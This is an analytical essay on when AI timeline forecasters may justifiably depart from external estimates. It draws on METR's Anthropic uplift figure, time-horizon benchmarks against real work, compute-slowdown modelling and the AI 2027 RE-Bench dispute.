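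A modeller can't enter METR's figure as uplift. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence, while the company's progress only doubled. Both figures can be roughly right. If half of the earlier progress came from compute, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.9 times, then people and AI together would be making software progress about 2.4 times as fast as before. With 12 times the labour, that implies an exponent α of 0.36 in Kwa's equation, at the top of Kwa's range. If the staff exaggerated their productivity, the true exponent is higher.

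The size of the speed-up has a large effect on a forecast. Assuming the speed-up grows no further, progress that would have taken four years at the old pace takes 3.1 years at 1.3 times that pace, 2 years at twice that pace and 1.3 years at three times that pace.

### When readers can't check the estimate

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to depend on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, so even readers with full access might have reached different figures.

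Modellers can't have tuned METR's figure to get the date they wanted, but they also can't reconstruct or update it. A reader who suspects that the true factor is 1.4 can't find which step went wrong, and a modeller who wants next year's figure has to wait until METR is invited back.

There are still reasons to give it considerable weight. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, a news story, reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement isn't an independent check. He defended the redactions,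 saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Public data can confirm part of the result. As Zvi notes, someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that capability jumped once and that the rate of progress was the same before and after. The scores of internal models rule that out and raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders therefore can't yet test the evidence for continuing acceleration.

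For now, a modeller should treat the figure, which describes only one company, as a well-informed judgement and use the range of 1.3 to 3 instead of the narrower interval from the index. If Anthropic releases the models behind the recent scores, outsiders can test them to see whether the acceleration was real. They still won't be able to tell how much of it AI caused, because the evidence for that is largely redacted.

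## When departing from an external estimate is justified

An external estimate may not hold outside the setting where it was measured. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, describes one company in one year, so a modeller who wants to use it for the whole industry, or for 2028, has to decide whether it still applies.

A published estimate can be accurate and still be the wrong value for a model. Economists have argued about this problem for decades. In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* (1996), Lars Peter Hansen and James Heckman criticised colleagues for taking the parameters of whole-economy models from studies of individual households and firms. They said economists had no ready stock of reliable estimates to use. For example, these models need a value for how much more people work when wages rise temporarily. A study of men with steady jobs can measure how many extra hours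 they work. Across an economy, total hours also change because people start or stop working, so the same wage rise can have a much larger effect.

Robert Lucas described a related problem in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship measured under one policy may disappear under another. For example, high inflation often went together with low unemployment. But if a central bank raises inflation on purpose, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and employers no longer have a reason to hire more. Trends in AI can stop holding for the same reason. Developers decided how much effort to put into efficiency while they could get several times more computing power every year, and they might decide differently if they couldn't.

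Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2014), worked out conditions under which researchers can carry a result to a new population. Suppose they test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, and the trial measured the effect in each age group, then

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of New York's population)

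If the cities differ only in ways that don't change the effect, the researchers can use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If the treatment works differently in New York for reasons nobody has measured, reweighting won't help and they need data from New York.

For timeline models, there are five good grounds for departing from an external estimate:

- The source measured a different quantity from the one the parameter represents.
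- The conditions that produced a trend are ending.
- Newer or better data exist.
- The estimate already includes an effect that the model adds separately.
- The value conflicts with the model's other inputs or with what has already happened.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

As METR explains in its January note, a time horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, on tasks like those in the test. People often use time horizons as if they measured something else, but a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for four hours, or that a company can hand over every four-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. Unlike most jobs that take months, none of them involve working with other people.

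Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Whether a departure is justified also depends on the kind of work. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Better-paid programming jobs presumably take longer, but on a set of paid jobs OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and how often a model succeeded, and METR doesn't know why.

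Witkin makes harsher criticisms in *Against the METR graph*. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. Witkin also found that about 60% of the task families he could identify from METR's main source carried some risk that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

METR has since added tasks that require judgement. In its November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because developers can check answers automatically.

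Companies have begun to publish data on real research work. In the November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time inside those companies. Allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

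If Naam is right only about the level, the forecast changes moderately. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Slower growth would matter much more, because every remaining doubling would take longer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives:

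| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon for real work grows about as fast as the benchmark's. At 80%, it grows very slowly, as Naam says, but this result is fragile. If October's rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon's doubling time would be under eight months, while the 50% horizon's would hardly change. Naam works from fuller monthly data, which should give a better estimate at the 80% level than two figures can.

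Success rates also depend on what researchers ask the agents to do. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If agents did only these two kinds of work, increasing the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the models. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula could correct for this, but the modeller would need to know what share of all AI research work each kind makes up.

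The best reply to Naam is that much of the gap in level may come from a difference in units. METR's task times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and METR estimated that an expert who knew the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, the gap could shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold.

Forecasters can also allow for the remaining gap when they choose the horizon an AI would need. titotal (2025) notes in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that Lifland set his requirement as high as ten years for this reason. A modeller who kept Lifland's ten years and also lowered the starting horizon to match real work would count the same gap twice.

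METR is more confident in the slope of its long-run trend than in any one model's horizon, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this for errors in the human times. Neither shows that the slope holds for real jobs. The gap in level is a further reason to give the starting horizon a wide range, and the slow growth at 80% success is a reason to put less trust in forecasts that depend on that reliability. The case for lowering the growth rate still depends on a few months of data from one company.

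### When the conditions behind a trend are ending

Even an accurately measured trend can stop when its cause runs out. Growth in compute is an obvious candidate, since the leading developers can't outgrow the world's chip supply for long. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive what a slowdown would do to time horizons. They start with two equations:

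Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unspecified function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The second equation resembles Kwa's, but its only input is experiments. More experiments improve algorithms faster, while a positive β makes each further improvement harder to find.

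If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too:

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

If algorithms improved faster than this, the rising difficulty would outweigh the extra experiments and slow them down. If they improved more slowly, the extra experiments would speed them up. With compute growing as fast as it has been, this adjustment takes only months. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

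growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. All the growth rates here are logarithmic. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, and halving one halves the other.

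The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's projection of its spending, as reported in 2025. Projected growth slows from about 2028, and the forecast assumes that the rate for 2029 to 2030 then continues. Compared with the simple trend, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later at 80% success.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halved after three years, a milestone that had been four years away would take five years, and one that had been six years away would take nine.

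Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. A single value of γ accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size against training text. But the horizon levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. A version in which γ falls as compute grows fitted a little better and gave much longer delays, with a one-week horizon at 50% success arriving seven years late instead of two.

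If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But adding AI researchers could change the result completely, because the derivation rules out a feedback loop in which better software speeds up research without more compute.

METR's findings at Anthropic count against that assumption, because METR attributed most of the acceleration there to AI. But the cause is still in dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

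An expected slowdown in compute growth is therefore a good reason to lower a growth rate, and this derivation gives the size of the reduction. The resulting rate is best used as the slow case in a forecast that also includes a case with feedback.

### Newer or better data

Replacing an old estimate with a newer one is usually easy to defend, but newer data aren't always better. The compute-slowdown study also estimated algorithmic progress, at a factor of about 3.5 a year. Its estimate is more recent than Ho and colleagues' factor of 3 and covers the later stages of training. But its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, and its value for γ comes from only two families of models, so it is a better reason to widen the range than to change the central value.

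METR's January revision of its time horizons is a stronger case. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Both changes improve the measurement whether they make progress look faster or slower.

Forecasters also choose when to update. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can fully take over a company's AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but complained that forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

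A modeller who updates only after dramatic news will miss evidence that builds up slowly, and may give more attention to news that fits their own view. Updating on a fixed schedule reduces both problems.

### Double counting and conflicting values

After titotal's review, the *AI 2027* team dropped its argument that the growth of time horizons was probably speeding up because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. The delay was reportedly seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. But titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay implies slower growth. METR dates each model by its release, so the shrinking delay already makes the measured trend steeper.

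Suppose two models came out 24 months apart and the horizon doubled six times in between, so the measured doubling time is 4 months. If the first came out 7 months after its training ended and the second only 1 month after, their training ended 30 months apart and the real doubling time was 5 months. The modeller should therefore lengthen the published doubling time or leave it alone, but not shorten it.

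The model's doubling time had the same kind of problem. The model lowered it from 4.5 months to about 3 for a later starting date, partly because growth would have sped up by then. But it used the lower value in every simulation, including those that were supposed to have a constant doubling time.

The lower value also conflicted with a later step, which again assumed a doubling time of 3 months even though the horizon would have doubled about eight more times by then. In simulations where each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.3 months. A conflict like this means that at least one value is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Epoch AI could more easily decide what to change when its investment forecast implied an unreasonable demand for electricity, because it had outside evidence on electricity supply.

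Observed history can also rule out a value, though it often leaves a wide range possible. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the world's current output, around the end of 2031. Every earlier technology sector stopped growing this fast long before it neared that size. The project still gives the extrapolation some weight, because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

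METR's data are also consistent with a wide range of forecasts. Of six illustrative curves that titotal based on the data, five reached the six-week horizon on dates ranging from mid-2026 to 2031.

### The dispute over RE-Bench

The most disputed departure in the *AI 2027* model concerned RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters' preferred version of the model began with the date when AI would score 1.5, their estimate of what the best human could achieve. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores and got an 80% interval for that date of early 2026 to early 2027.

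Each forecaster entered their own dates into the simulation instead of using this result. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and the other forecaster's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

titotal objected that readers would think the benchmark data had determined the starting date, when nothing in the code used them. titotal had first accused the write-up of leaving out the forecasters' own dates, but then found them in a table and apologised. The rest of the complaint remained, since the fitted curve looked like part of the model and wasn't.

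titotal also considered the fit almost worthless. Past scores can't show where a logistic curve will level off until growth has clearly slowed, so the forecasters had guessed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, scores already seemed close to their maximum. The write-up said that the ceiling made little difference, but it had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all of them above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target.

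Lifland replied that forecasters should be free to adjust a fitted result for things the data leave out. The evidence also supported him on the curve's ceiling, which could not be 0.5 because reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. He agreed that the write-up should have made the adjusted dates clear, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

Lifland was right to reject the lower ceiling, and anyone could check the reason, but it didn't establish that the ceiling was 2.0. The case for replacing the curve's dates was much weaker. Both forecasters saw the same curve, but Lifland moved the end of its interval almost four years later and the other forecaster moved it a few months earlier, so at least one of them must have relied on something other than their shared evidence. Their dates may have been reasonable opinions, but they were elicited estimates, and the write-up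 should have shown the forecast with the fitted curve alongside the forecast with their own dates.

### Shifting, widening, replacing or adjusting the output

Even a good reason to depart from an estimate may support only one kind of change:

| Change | What the modeller does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Moves the central value | Evidence gives a direction and a size |
| Widen | Keeps the central value but extends the range | The estimate is doubtful, but the error could go either way |
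| Replace | Discards the estimate and uses another | A better measurement of the right quantity exists |
| Adjust the output | Leaves the inputs alone and changes the final date | The problem doesn't belong to any one input |

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the error bars were too wide to tell whether progress had really sped up. Because the apparent speed-up could be noise, extending the upper end of the range would be safer than raising the growth rate in response to this one result.

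Widening a range can change a forecast a great deal even if the median stays the same. Suppose the median wait is six years and the 80% interval is 4 to 9 years. With a lognormal distribution, the chance of a wait under three years is about 1%. If the interval widens to 2 to 18 years, that chance rises to 21%.

Lifland adjusted only the final output of the December 2025 AI Futures Model. With his parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo's instinct was that the model's dates were too late, but he mostly followed the model.

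Adjusting the output leaves the model intact, so a reader can reject the adjustment and keep the rest. But a single adjustment made for several reasons is hard to examine or update. Lifland could have made the data shortage a parameter with its own range and revised it as evidence came in. Unknown errors can't be made into a parameter. They could move the date in either direction, so they support a wider range more clearly than a later median.

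Lifland's evidence for the direction was his experience with the *AI 2027* model. The model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. He moved his own forecast to 2030, and by late 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But he was judging the adjustment against a newer forecast rather than an actual outcome. By November 2026 he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and in the project's model that milestone comes after the Automated Coder. If his new forecast is right, the model's original date was too late and his adjustment increased the error.

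### Testing a departure

A departure is more than a preference if it passes four tests:

- The modeller states the reason before seeing what the change does to the date.
- Evidence determines both the direction and the size of the change.
- The modeller would accept equally strong evidence for a change in the opposite direction.
- The modeller publishes the result with and without the change.

The compute-slowdown forecast does well on the last three tests. Past data determine how much the horizon's growth slows, the same formula would speed it up if compute grew faster, and the charts show both paths. A web app lets users enter their own compute path. The forecast could still be badly wrong if AI is already speeding up research, because the tests check how the modeller made the change, not whether the result is true.

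Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress meets the tests less well. Her reasons supported slower progress, but they didn't show why the halving time should double rather than rise by a fifth or quadruple. She accepted that others might adjust the figure in the opposite direction, but her single value didn't reflect that possibility. Outsiders can't tell whether she chose the value before seeing the resulting date. Keeping the published rate as the central value and widening the range on both sides would have met the tests better.

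Epoch AI's poll, which was used to adjust the rate of progress measured in computer vision to AI in general, is better in some ways. Asking several people makes it harder for one modeller to pick a convenient value, and the resulting range allowed for faster progress as well as slower. But the median, which cut the measured rate by a third, was only the opinion of staff at the organisation that built the model, and they could probably guess how their answers would affect the date. Vision may not represent other kinds of AI, which was a good reason to be less certain of the rate but not to cut it by a third. A wide distribution for the multiplier, centred on 1, would have expressed that uncertainty without lowering the median rate.

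The tests can't settle every case. When nobody has measured a parameter, there is no external estimate to depart from, so the tests can't help the modeller choose a starting value. When published rates of 3 and 6 times a year both seem relevant, choosing either one departs from the other. Stating a reason first, like setting rules in advance, proves little if the modeller can already guess how the choice will affect the date.

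It is unclear how to adjust an estimate when the evidence shows the direction of its error but not the size. Benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work, so applying a benchmark horizon unchanged to real jobs is probably wrong, but any particular correction is partly a guess. A reasonable compromise is a range that runs from the unadjusted value to the value after the largest correction the evidence could support.

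Departures that are each justified can still bias a forecast when combined. A modeller who looks harder for reasons to expect slow progress than fast progress might find four good ones, each of which cuts a growth rate by 20%, and end up with 41% of the published rate. To catch this, readers need to know which adjustments the modeller considered and rejected. Lifland published his December 2025 forecast with a list of all the adjustments he had considered.
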